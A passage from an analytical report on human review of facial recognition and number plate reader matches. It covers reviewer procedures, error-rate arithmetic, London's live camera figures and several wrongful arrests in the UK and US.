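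They also report results from South Wales Police, whose system returned 200 candidates per search in 2017 and 2018. When an operator found a possible match, it was ranked first 60 per cent of the time and in the top ten 90 per cent of the time. About a tenth of the possible matches came from the other 190 places. Nobody checked whether the operators were right, and they may have favoured faces near the top, so these figures don't measure the system's accuracy.

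Ten faces is a reasonable starting limit for a candidate list, because a longer list makes a wrong acceptance more likely. If the person being searched for isn't in the database and a reviewer wrongly accepts 2 per cent of candidates, the chance of accepting at least one from a list of *k* faces is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, assuming the decisions are independent. That is 18 per cent for ten candidates, 64 per cent for 50 and 98 per cent for 200. An agency can allow more than ten in a serious case if it records the reason.

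No study cited here establishes how much time a comparison needs, although 20 seconds was too little for the fingerprint experts. Noyes and Hill add that accuracy falls during long sessions. It makes sense to limit the length of a shift rather than the time per case.

When staff are short, the close calls should get the extra attention. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzara, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) calculated the effect of having people review a tenth of the pairs that two algorithms had judged. Starting with the pairs on which the algorithms disagreed or were least certain raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points without that priority. This method could help police decide which matches need a third opinion, but they shouldn't use it to decide which matches go without review, because a close lookalike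 can get a very high score.

### Which answers to allow

A rating scale records the difference between a reluctant "yes" and a certain one, which a yes-or-no form does not, and lets the agency decide later how strong a rating to require. The form also needs a separate answer for images that are too poor to compare. Without it, reviewers have to make a judgement about the face even when they lack the evidence for one.

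Reviewers use the same rating scale differently. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used all seven points, while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. If a super-recogniser answers +3 and an examiner answers −1, the average is +1, so the more confident reviewer decides the result. A mixed team should set a minimum rating for each reviewer as well as looking at the average.

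### Checking the machine or judging separately

There are two ways to use a person and an algorithm together. Usually, the reviewer sees the software's answer and makes the final decision by confirming or overruling it. In the other method, the reviewer rates the faces without seeing the software's score, so the score can't influence the rating, and a fixed formula then combines the two.

Phillips and colleagues tried the second method in 2018. According to UNSW, averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores produced perfect accuracy on their test, better than either achieved alone. Averaging several people's ratings came close to perfect. A gain from combining people with algorithms is plausible because they find different pairs difficult. But only eight of the 20 pairs showed different people, and getting all eight right is compatible with an error rate of up to 31 per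 cent on such pairs.

A larger analysis suggests when averaging helps. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, measured accuracy by the chance that a random same-person pair gets a higher rating than a random different-person pair. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Their "proximal accuracy rule" combines a person with a machine only if their scores are close:

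1. Measure the person and the machine on the same test.
2. Convert the machine's similarity scores to the range of the human ratings.
3. If the gap in accuracy is within a set limit, average the two ratings for each pair.
4. If the gap is larger, use the machine's answer alone.

For example, if a test's similarity scores range from 0 to 1, a score of 0.8 becomes +1.8 on a scale from −3 to +3. Averaging that with a reviewer's rating of −2 gives −0.1, just on the "different" side.

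The researchers applied the rule to existing data from the 2018 test and from another test with 73 people and 84 pairs. For each test, they chose the limit that gave the best overall result.

| | 73 people, 84 pairs | 184 people, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best limit on the gap | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone combined with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people within the limit combined | 0.969 | 0.975 |

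On the first test, a person could be noticeably less accurate than the machine and still improve the combined result. But when everyone was paired with the machine, about a quarter of the pairs were less accurate than the machine alone, and on the second test pairing everyone lowered the average accuracy. The gains from the rule are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each limit and measured its benefit on the same data. The limit for one test was also twice the limit for the other, so an agency can't copy either.

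More seriously, the rule could let through false matches that a person would catch. The algorithms date from 2015 and 2017, and current software is so accurate on good photographs that many reviewers would fall outside the limit, leaving the decision to the machine. Yet untrained volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment rejected 79 per cent of even the hardest false matches, all of which the software had accepted. An agency trying to avoid wrongful arrests can therefore use a combined score to send a case for more review, but should never use it to overturn a person's rejection.

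### What a second reviewer adds

The EU's two-person rule requires both people to confirm a match. Suppose each accepts 21 per cent of false matches and 67 per cent of true ones, as the volunteers did on the hardest pairs. If their errors are independent, both will accept 4.4 per cent of false matches (0.21 × 0.21) and 45 per cent of true ones (0.67 × 0.67), so the rule would discard more than half of the true matches.

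Errors are rarely independent, because a lookalike that fools one person is more likely to fool another. If *p* is the share that each reviewer accepts and *r* is the correlation between their decisions, then:

chance that both accept = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers accept about 13 per cent of false matches (0.044 + 0.083). Once the first reviewer has accepted a false match, the second accepts it 60 per cent of the time instead of 21 per cent.

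| Rule | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 21% | 67% |
| Two must confirm, independent | 4.4% | 45% |
| Two must confirm, correlation of 0.5 | 13% | 56% |
| Two of three must confirm, independent | 11% | 75% |

A single reviewer could also accept fewer false matches by being more cautious. To accept only 4.4 per cent of them, a reviewer of the same ability would keep just 32 per cent of true matches. Two independent reviewers keep 45 per cent at that rate, so the second reviewer improves accuracy. At a correlation of 0.5 between the reviewers, however, the two accept 13 per cent of false matches and keep 56 per cent of true ones. One more cautious reviewer could keep 54 per cent at the same false-match rate, so the agency would be paying a second person for almost no improvement.

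The choice of rule depends on how often the software's results are wrong before review. If 900 of 1,000 results are false, requiring both of two reviewers to confirm a match lets through about 40 false matches and 45 true ones, while requiring two out of three lets through about 102 false and 75 true. If only 50 are false, the first rule lets through about two false matches and 427 true ones, and the second about six false and 708 true. Searches without a threshold resemble the first case, so both reviewers should have to confirm. Two out of three may be better for a system whose results are usually right.

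### What makes the second review independent

The second reviewer must not know the first one's answer. If staff ask for a second review only after the first reviewer confirms a match, the second can infer this from the request. The coordinator should therefore send every list to both people, or mix in enough rejected lists that the second reviewer can't infer the first one's answer. The second reviewer should also get the whole list in a new random order, without any sign of which face the first one chose.

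Both people should submit their ratings before they talk, so that any disagreement is recorded and a senior colleague can't talk anyone out of a rating. To avoid the same pressure, the second reviewer shouldn't report to the first. Discussion isn't harmful in itself. The 2025 paper by Phillips and colleagues cites research in which pairs who talked gained about as much accuracy as pairs whose separate ratings were averaged.

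The second reviewer shouldn't know what witnesses have said, either. After two bank robberies in the United States in 2014, police arrested Steve Talley, whose estranged ex-wife had identified him in camera footage. An FBI face examiner later supported her identification. Talley was innocent, but spent almost two months in maximum-security detention and lost his job. If the examiner knew about the ex-wife's identification, the examiner's was not independent of it.

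Two reviewers' errors won't be fully independent even if neither knows the other's decision, because both look at the same deceptive faces. Pairing an examiner with a super-recogniser might help, since Hahn and colleagues found that they judge differently, but nobody has shown that different faces mislead them. An agency can estimate how correlated its reviewers' errors are by giving them the same set of known false matches.

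### After a rejection

If a reviewer rejects a candidate, the investigator must not receive that person's name. Passing it on "for information" would remove the protection the review is meant to provide. The report should say only that the search found no match, and investigators should continue with other evidence.

Staff could also get around a rejection by cropping the probe, brightening it and searching again. If each attempt has a 4.4 per cent chance of ending in a false confirmation, five independent attempts have a 20 per cent chance of producing at least one. A new search should require a better image or another specific reason, and the log should include the number of earlier searches.

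When the reviewers disagree or find the image too poor to judge, the coordinator can ask for another frame from the same camera. The agency should treat the new image as a new case and assign reviewers who have not seen the first.

### A model procedure

The numbers here are examples that an agency would need to test on its own images and staff.

| Step | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| A coordinator rejects any probe below a fixed image quality | An analyst linked Robert Williams to a theft from a picture the analyst had described as poor |
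| Only people who pass a test on real casework, including the software's own false matches, may review | Passport officers with years of experience did no better than students, and trainees felt they had improved when they had not |
| The reviewer describes the probe before seeing any candidate | FBI examiners read details of Mayfield's print into the print from Madrid |
| The reviewer sees at most ten candidates, in random order, with dates but no scores, names or case facts | Examiners favoured the print at the top of the list, and mock reviewers favoured the man with convictions |
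| The reviewer takes as long as each case needs, within a limited shift | Fingerprint experts with 20 seconds per pair accepted 8.5 per cent of false matches |
| The reviewer rates each candidate from −3 to +3 or marks the image as unusable | People stayed confident when faces became too blurred to compare |
| A second person does the same without knowing the first answer | Three more examiners supported the FBI's wrong identification of Mayfield after learning of it |
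| Unless both give the same candidate at least +2, the investigator receives no name | In a mock search, 74 per cent of people chose an innocent man from the list |
| The log keeps every search, rating, rejection and repeat | British inspectors could not establish whether biased software had contributed to wrongful arrests |

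## Review on the spot: live cameras, phone apps and number plate readers

The model procedure in the previous section lets two people take as long as they need to compare pictures, and a suspect they reject never hears about it. When a live camera flags a passer-by, officers have only seconds before that person walks out of sight. If they can't tell from the pictures whether the match is correct, they have to stop the person to find out, so they stop some innocent people. In London in 2025, officers approached most of the people live cameras had wrongly flagged, and cleared them by talking to them.

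### From alert to arrest

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used live facial recognition routinely since January 2020. Its current policy took effect in September 2024, and the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026) describes it in detail. An alert goes through these steps:

1. The system sends an alert when a passing face matches someone on the watchlist, which held about 15,500 entries on average in the policy's first eight months. Everyone else's face stays blurred on the operator's screen.
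2. A specially trained "engagement officer" compares the two images and decides whether the match is viable. An operator watches the video feed and supports the officers.
3. If the match looks viable, an officer approaches the person and starts a conversation.
4. Officers make further enquiries, for example by looking at documents and checking police records.
5. They let the person go or make an arrest.

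Under the policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, and an alert alone is not sufficient grounds for an arrest, a search or detention. But the policy also sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, which gives an unsure officer a reason to go ahead. If the person does not cooperate, an officer who honestly believes an immediate arrest is necessary can make it first and carry out the checks afterwards. Someone who reacts angrily to a mistaken stop may therefore be arrested before the checks are done.

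The policy relies on training, but the data protection regulator found that the Met does not refresh its live facial recognition training or officially record who has completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

### The Met's figures

The Metropolitan Police's latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025, when the force scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*. It counted ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

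Evidence in the High Court case allows an estimate of the number of alerts. A statistician for the Equality and Human Rights Commission calculated that positive identifications averaged 0.06 per cent of the watchlist per deployment, or about nine. That makes about 1,200 over the 130 deployments he studied, in which the cameras scanned 1.7 million faces. At the same rate, three million faces would produce roughly 2,000 alerts, of which about 0.5 per cent would be false and just under half would lead to an arrest.

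The court also published figures for other periods:

| Period | Threshold | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.60 until June, 0.64 from 25 July | One per 33,435 faces, or 2.1% of alerts |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None in 453 alerts |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | Twelve, of which four led to no contact with police |

The annual report records ten false alerts in more than three million faces, or fewer than one per 300,000. This is about a ninth of the rate in early 2024. The higher threshold is the most likely reason for the drop, although the Met also narrowed its rules on who could go on a watchlist that September.

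By comparison, the officers' check of the pictures did little. It spared at most four of the 12 people flagged in 2025, and some of those four may have walked away before anyone reached them. Untrained volunteers in the experiments described earlier rejected 79 per cent of the hardest false matches. Twelve cases are too few for a firm comparison, but two features of the task would explain a poor result. The strict threshold leaves only close lookalikes, and officers who expect to settle doubts by talking to the person have less reason to reject a match from the pictures.

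The Met, like Essex Police, decides for itself which alerts were false. The Met says its cameras in Croydon, mounted on lampposts and monitored remotely, scanned almost half a million people and produced one false alert. Statewatch's *England* points out that outsiders cannot check this claim because the Met has not released the full evaluation.

Eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report involved Black people. The Met called the imbalance "not statistically significant" and cited the small sample, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether it was significant depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras. If half of them were Black, a system with equal error rates would have at least eight of ten false alerts involve Black people about 5 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent were Black, that would happen about 0.2 per cent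 of the time. The Met would need to publish the ethnic mix of the crowds to support its claim.

### Officers in the early trials

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, the University of Essex researchers who observed the Met's early trials, also recorded how officers handled the alerts. Officers judged 26 of the 42 alerts credible and rejected 16. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were not the person on the watchlist. If all 16 rejected alerts were false, officers caught about half of the false matches by comparing the pictures. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to act on an alert unless they saw a reason not to. They also thought a court might well find the trials unlawful, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

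At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police's system produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong, so operators had to dismiss most of them. Cardiff University researchers who evaluated the trial suggested calling the technology "assisted" facial recognition, because it depended so heavily on the operator's judgement. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against the force, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The court did not rule on how well officers compared faces.

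Both forces used older software at a time when false alerts were common, whereas officers in London now see perhaps one in 200.

### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, walked past live cameras near London Bridge. The system matched him to his brother, who was wanted by a court for breaching bail and was accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

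Officers stopped Thompson and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). They let him go after looking at police records about his brother and seeing a picture of his passport on his phone. Jones (2026) reports in *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London* that, by Thompson's account, his bank cards and passport did not convince the officers.

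The visual comparison failed because brothers can look very alike. The records and the passport prevented a wrongful arrest, but only after police had stopped and threatened an innocent man. The wanted man's file may well have contained the clue they needed, since Thompson was the alleged victim in the case. An officer who suspects a family resemblance should check the record for relatives before asking for fingerprints. Refusing to give them is also poor evidence of guilt, because innocent people have good reasons to refuse.

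Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court and lost in April 2026. The judges ruled that the September 2024 policy limits officers' discretion enough to be lawful. They did not rule on whether the stop, which took place under an earlier policy, was lawful, or on whether live facial recognition is a good way to police. Thompson and Carlo intend to appeal.

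### The roofer who went to court

In October 2025, Met officers at a live camera deployment in Harlesden, north-west London, handcuffed Colin McMahon, a 59-year-old roofer, and accused him of stealing £300 worth of furniture from Ikea that February. Starkey (2026) reports in *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'* that McMahon had been running an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting ten miles away at the time of the alleged theft, and that magistrates acquitted him in 2026. Big Brother Watch says the police held him for 24 hours.

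The officers compared him with the thief after the system had picked him out, when they had reason to look for similarities. According to court documents, he had "the same glasses, similar facial features, a skinny body structure and similar white shoes". Many men are thin and wear glasses and white shoes, and shoes seen in October are weak evidence about a theft in February. McMahon said the thief was skinnier and walked differently. Someone could have checked the walk by watching the video again.

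The error may have happened before McMahon reached the cameras. The Met discussed retrospective searches in its response to the case, which suggests that software may have wrongly matched him to the shop's footage and that police then put him on the watchlist. No published account confirms this. If so, the live alert was correct, because he was the man on the list. His documents would then have confirmed the match instead of clearing him, and only his alibi could have shown the mistake.

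It would also affect how to read the Met's statistics. According to The Record, Met commissioner Mark Rowley said that police arrested nobody in 2025 whom the cameras had misidentified. That could be true even though officers arrested an innocent man at a live deployment that year. Big Brother Watch has asked the police how many innocent people they have put on watchlists. The count of false alerts does not include that number.

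### Face searches on an officer's phone

*Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reports that South Wales and Gwent police already use operator-initiated facial recognition, which lets officers run face searches from their phones, and that Merseyside Police put it on 125 phones in a pilot area in November 2025. Officers typically use it when someone refuses to give a name or seems to have given a false one. Forces say it can also help identify people who are unconscious.

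A photograph taken with an officer's phone is usually better than a frame from a street camera, because the person is close and often standing still. But the review is weaker, because one officer may take the picture, run the search, compare the faces and act on the result. That officer may already suspect the person of lying and interpret a denial as another lie.

Merseyside allows a search only when officers have exhausted "other reasonable methods of identification". This limits how often people have to submit to a search, but officers then use the app when they have little left to check its answer against. Thompson could show a passport, but an unconscious person cannot dispute a wrong match. An officer who gets a match in these cases could ask a colleague who has not seen the result to compare the faces, or take the person's fingerprints where the law allows it.

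The testing evidence for phone searches is limited. The National Physical Laboratory's Cognitec test covered smartphone photographs but not officers' decisions. West Midlands Police also searches images from body-worn cameras "in real time", and results from posed smartphone portraits may not apply to those images.

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people and check their immigration status. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media in October 2025 that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they had told the committee that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is not a citizen. This is his account of what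 officials said, not a published rule. If officers do ignore such evidence, their review defeats its own purpose, because they disregard the document that should expose a false match.

According to the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory, released in January 2026, the app has been in use since May 2025 and ICE's impact assessment is still in progress. The White House memorandum described earlier requires agencies to complete such an assessment before deploying a high-impact system. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a wrong match in immigration enforcement could lead to an American citizen being detained or deported.

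### Number plate readers

An officer can check a number plate reader's result more reliably than a face match, because anyone who can see the plate can read it. Several of the best-known plate reader mistakes happened because nobody checked the result against the plate.

In March 2009, a number plate reader in San Francisco misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7, which matched her Lexus saloon to a stolen truck. The officers with the camera could not read the plate clearly in the dark, so they gave the dispatcher the misread number, and the dispatcher confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle. The sergeant who stopped Green did not read her plate first. Officers pointed guns at her, made her kneel and handcuffed her. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find the stop unreasonable, and the city later paid her $495,000.

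A correct plate reading can also lead police to the wrong vehicle. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was driving with four girls aged six to 17. Officers made the girls lie face down in a car park and handcuffed some of them. Gilliam's plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana. The officers could have caught the mistake by checking either the state or the type of vehicle. In 2024, Aurora agreed to pay $1.9 million.

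Neither check helps when the "hot list", the police's list of wanted vehicles, is out of date. In November 2018, deputies in Contra Costa County, California, stopped Brian Hofer at gunpoint in a rental car. According to his lawsuit, the police had already recovered the car after an earlier theft, but it was still on the list. The plate, make and colour all matched, so only a call to the agency that had reported the theft could have revealed the error. FBI rules require police to confirm matches from the FBI's national database in this way before acting on them.

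An officer can make most of these checks from behind the moving car:

1. Read the plate on the car, not the number on the screen.
2. Compare the issuing state, make, model and colour with the record.
3. Give the dispatcher the number as read from the car.
4. Ask the agency that listed the vehicle whether it is still looking for it.

Even a confirmed match doesn't mean the driver stole the car. Officers might reasonably skip the fourth check if the driver is fleeing or someone is in danger, but they have time for the first two when the car is parked or waiting at a red light.

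### Alerts in shops

Shop staff usually have less training than police and cannot look up a customer's identity in official records. They can respond to an alert by following, searching or ejecting the customer, without arresting anyone.

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. In a December 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had loaded it with poor photographs and failed to train staff properly. Employees confronted customers because of false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology in its shops.

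The complaint describes one watchlist photograph that generated more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 shops, in cities as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. No shoplifter could have visited them all. An employee who received one of these alerts had no way to know about the others, but head office could have spotted the pattern and removed the photograph. An automatic limit on alerts per entry would do the same.

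In Britain, the company Facewatch sends shops more than 500,000 alerts a year and leaves staff to decide what to do, according to Fraser Sampson, one of its directors. A former security guard claims to know of 10 to 15 cases in which staff maliciously added people to the watchlist, Biometric Update reports. Sampson says the system has safeguards against misuse. If the guard is right, the software could correctly recognise a customer who had done nothing wrong, and comparing the pictures carefully would only confirm the match.

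In August 2026, two managers at a Sainsbury's supermarket in East Dulwich, south London, told Matt Arnold that they could not serve him because of an earlier incident, and asked him to leave. He had just scanned his shopping and loyalty card, according to Slashdot's *Sainsbury's Store Pauses Facial Recognition After False Shoplifting Claim*. The OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026) attributes the mistake to the facial recognition software, which the shop then stopped using.

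Staff at another London Sainsbury's, in Elephant and Castle, made a different mistake early in 2026 when they ejected a customer called Warren Rajah after an alert about someone else. Sainsbury's said that the technology had worked and that its staff had approached the wrong person. Staff could have caught the mistake by comparing the picture from the alert with Rajah's face before they spoke to him. Rajah had to send Facewatch a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport to find out that he was not on its list.

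## Independent evidence before anyone acts

An officer who stops the wrong person after a live alert can often clear up the mistake by checking their passport. After a retrospective search, a passport only confirms that the person has the name the search returned. Police need evidence independent of the search to establish whether that person is the one in the footage. In most of the wrongful arrests described below, the evidence police had besides the match was another judgement that the suspect looked like the person in the footage.

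### What counts as corroboration

A match still needs other evidence after careful review. In the earlier example, where 900 of 1,000 reported matches were false, 74 per cent of the matches the reviewer accepted were still false. Extra reviewers would lower that figure, but they would add no new evidence because they would all be comparing the same two faces.

Eurasia Review proposes removing the software's suggestion from the case file and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the offence. A matching fingerprint from a burgled house passes this test, even if nobody thought to compare it with the suspect's until the search produced his name. Stolen goods in his home or a payment from his account at the scene also pass. A second officer's opinion that the faces match fails, because it depends on the same resemblance. A criminal record also fails, because it doesn't connect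 him to this particular offence.

Some independent evidence is weak, such as the fact that a candidate lives in the town where the crime took place. If a tenth of the people in a database live there, a list of 50 wrong candidates will include about five locals by chance.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is to turn up if the person is guilty than if he is innocent. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and:

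odds of guilt afterwards = odds of guilt before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so evidence that would turn up just as often against an innocent person adds nothing.

### Why a line-up repeats the search

In a photo line-up, police show a witness the suspect's picture among pictures of people they know to be innocent, called fillers. Police usually suspect him for some reason other than his appearance, perhaps because a neighbour saw his van. If he is innocent, any resemblance to the culprit is a coincidence, so the witness has little reason to pick him over the fillers.

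When a face search picks an innocent person, it is because he looks like the culprit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) makes this argument in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) for Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police wrongly arrested. The ACLU adds that police fill the rest of the lineup with people who resemble the person the search picked, so they usually look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who remembers the culprit well may therefore choose him.

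Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a witness picks the culprit 60 per cent of the time when he is in the line-up. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio for a pick is 60/10, or 6. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40 per cent of the time, the ratio is only 60/40, or 1.5. The table starts from the 26 per cent chance, in the earlier example, that an accepted match was correct.

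| | Ordinary suspect | Candidate from a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of one pick | 6 | 1.5 |
| Chance of guilt after one pick | 68% | 35% |
| Chance of guilt after two witnesses pick him | 93% | 44% |

A detective who treats a line-up with a lookalike suspect like an ordinary one will be far too confident, especially with two witnesses. Even 44 per cent is probably too high, because the same lookalike can mislead both witnesses. The line-up is also less useful for clearing a lookalike. If the witness does not pick the suspect, the odds of guilt fall to 44 per cent of their previous level for an ordinary suspect, but only to 67 per cent for a lookalike.

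*Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects* tested 8,925 people and compared unfair line-ups, in which a distinctive suspect stood out, with three fair methods that police use. In the unfair line-ups, people were more willing to choose the suspect and worse at telling a guilty suspect from an innocent one.

In three other experiments, choosing fillers who looked more like the suspect reduced correct identifications of the culprit but did little to protect innocent suspects. Choosing fillers who looked more like the culprit did protect innocent suspects, although witnesses also identified the culprit less often. None of this work measured how often witnesses choose a lookalike found by software, so the 40 per cent above is still a guess.

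### Two line-ups in Jacksonville

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl under 12 out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The ACLU's complaint alleges that an officer photographed the restaurant's video screen with his phone. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office then allegedly ran a search, apparently with those photographs, and reported a "93% match" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The complaint also alleges that two months after the incident, the restaurant's manager picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure".

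She had also told police that the man was a regular customer, which was unlikely for someone who lived 300 miles away. Number plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after. When an officer telephoned him, Dillon said he had never visited the city and described a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the warrant application omitted all of this and stated that the manager had chosen "the same subject" as the software, as if the two identifications were independent.

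If the plate readers would have recorded a guilty man's car 70 per cent of the time, the blank search multiplies the odds that Dillon is guilty by 0.3. Combined with a line-up ratio of 1.5, it multiplies those odds by 0.45, so the two results together would make him less likely to be guilty than he was before either. The blank search does not prove him innocent, because a reader can miss a car and a culprit can travel in someone else's.

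The police had a better way to look for the culprit, one that did not depend on the name the software returned. He seems to have ordered his food online or through an app, which would have left payment or contact details, and a regular customer would probably appear in older footage. The complaint alleges that nobody asked for the order details or the footage.

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville learned a car he had bought from a stranger in a supermarket car park was stolen. The sheriff's office ran surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson, who lived in North Carolina, as an "85% match". The buyer and his brother each picked Richardson from a line-up. Prosecutors said the match and the two identifications established probable cause, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping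 case*.

The sheriff's office defends the arrest by pointing out that both witnesses had spent about half an hour with the seller. Most witnesses get a much worse view, but a clear memory of the seller does not protect an innocent man who looks like him. In Action News Jax's *Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home, job*, Richardson's wife also says that none of the other people came close to looking like her husband. If she is right, he stood out even more.

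Richardson's timesheets showed that he had been at work nearly 400 miles away. He spent almost three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, and he says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

### Officers who compared the pictures themselves

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota. A woman had withdrawn thousands of dollars with a fake military identity card. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, working on a similar case, searched for the faces on the suspects' fake cards and got Lipps's name. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the bank's surveillance pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

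Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) describes how a Fargo detective then compared the bank's video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, and Lipps became a suspect. Fargo's police chief later acknowledged that someone who uses a fake card is not necessarily the person pictured on it. The software may therefore have correctly identified the person pictured on the card. In the published accounts, only the detective's comparison connected Lipps to the woman in the bank.

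Angela Lipps's lawyer had much stronger evidence in bank records, which showed her buying things in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The case ended on Christmas Eve 2025. Her lawyers told KFGO (*Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation*, 2026) that they had seen no attempt by officers to find out whether she had travelled to North Dakota.

Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. The city admits that its police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition, but denies that they relied on the match alone, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The department has since adopted a policy. Its interim chief told A&E Crime + Investigation that the original investigation "could have been more complete". He also said prosecutors might refile the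 charges if further investigation supported them.

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. The Police National Database had matched him to footage of the burglar. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police defended the arrest by saying officers made the decision on their "own visual assessment" after the match. Choudhury, who has a beard, says the burglar was clean-shaven and looked about ten years younger.

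He offered the arresting officers evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they held him for almost ten hours. He says the officers who came to interview him told him they already knew from comparing the footage with his picture that he was not the suspect. If so, officers in the same case reached opposite conclusions by the same method. The force told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the software. It later apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful.

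Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest in 2021. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, his solicitor, Gould (2026), lists the warning signs that police missed, including the distance, the age of the photograph and Choudhury's lack of convictions.

A long distance between a suspect's home and the crime is an especially useful warning that a match may be wrong, because national and statewide databases contain so many people who live far from any given crime. Distance can't clear anyone, since people do travel to commit crimes, but it gives police a specific question to answer before an arrest: what evidence places this person in that town on that day? Police may have good reason not to alert a burglary suspect who could hide the stolen goods, but they can often check his whereabouts without telling him, and they can look at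 any alibi he offers before they jail him.

### A correct match to the wrong man

In May 2025, a man on a dating app sent sexual messages to an undercover officer who was posing as a 13-year-old girl. He included two photographs of somebody else. The police searched with those photographs and correctly identified the person in them, a supermarket assistant manager in Jacksonville. Deputies arrested the manager at work six days after the conversation ended.

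Even a perfect algorithm and careful reviewers would have made the same identification, because the mistake was to assume that the man in the photographs had sent them. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) found no evidence that investigators had asked for the account's details or phone data before the arrest. The outlet reports that those records would have led to a man who had already pleaded guilty to the same offence. The photographs also did not match the account's profile picture, which should have raised doubts.

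Prosecutors dropped the charges, but a court had ordered the assistant manager to live apart from his two young children, and the case cost his family $45,000 in legal fees and lost wages. Anyone who posts photographs online could face the same accusation, so when a suspect sends an image, a match to that image should never count as evidence of who sent it.

### How many wrongful arrests

In its complaint, the ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect facial recognition results. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports at least 15 since 2019. The complaint names 14 people arrested in that period. The fifteenth is probably from Nevada. WUSF's *AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) includes Nevada in the ACLU's list of states, but the complaint has no case from there.

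Most of the lower counts are older. Excluding Nevada, the list had six people at the end of 2023 and nine at the end of August 2025, based on when the named cases became public. In April 2026, the ACLU described Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman arrested on a Maryland warrant, as the fourteenth. Richardson's case then brought the total to 15.

News4JAX (2026) reports a much higher figure, "more than two dozen", and attributes it to Dillon's lawyers. In their complaint, those lawyers give the number as 15 and name nearly all of the people, so 15 is better supported. Their list does not include the assistant manager, whose case became public in September 2026, or Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Kentucky man whose lawsuit is described below. Adding them gives 17, but only if the list includes correct matches that led police to the wrong person.

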